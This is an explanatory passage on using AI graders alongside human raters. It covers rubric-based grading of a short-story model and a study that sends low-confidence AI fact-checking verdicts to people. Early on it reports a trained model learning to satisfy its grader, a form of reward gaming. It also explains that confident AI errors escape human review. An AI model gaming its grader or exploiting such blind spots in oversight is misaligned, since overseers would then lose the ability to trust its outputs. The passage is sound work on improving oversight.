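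Rubrics seem safer for choosing between finished pieces of work than for training. When Ye and Benton put rubrics into the grader's instructions, the short-story model closed only about 35% of the gap between its starting performance and the best result. Updating the rubric after the first round hardly helped, because the model had already learned to satisfy the grader and rewording the rubric barely changed the grader's judgement.

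### Dividing the work by confidence

A developer can also save people's time by asking them only about outputs on which the AI grader is unsure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends combining AI and human ratings, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested one way to do it in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their AI rater searched the web to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. It checked each sentence 50 times and took the most common answer. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that answer.

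The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

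Showing raters the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected raised the combined accuracy further, to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and conclusion helped when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. After more practice, raters were right 82.7% of the time on their own, up from 75.1%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, conclusion and confidence now made them less accurate.

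The raters were not specialists, and anyone could research the sentences online. Sending 15% of the work to people saves more time with a novel or a large program, because each verdict takes longer. But an AI may be confidently wrong about things it has no way to know, such as an undocumented decision, and then nobody would ask the maintainers.

Confident mistakes were common even in this experiment. The AI grader got about 236 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 low-confidence sentences that people checked, so people never saw more than half of its errors. A developer therefore needs to audit some confident verdicts too. The grader was wrong on 39.5% of the low-confidence sentences but only 12.3% of all sentences, so a developer can't use the low-confidence ones alone to correct its average. People need to check both a random sample, to measure the grader's accuracy,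 and the doubtful cases, to correct individual verdicts.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become more accurate, partly because human values change and people are the source of information about what they want. A developer who has an AI predict people's verdicts instead of asking for them still needs some real verdicts to check the predictions, and needs more as the material and the models change.
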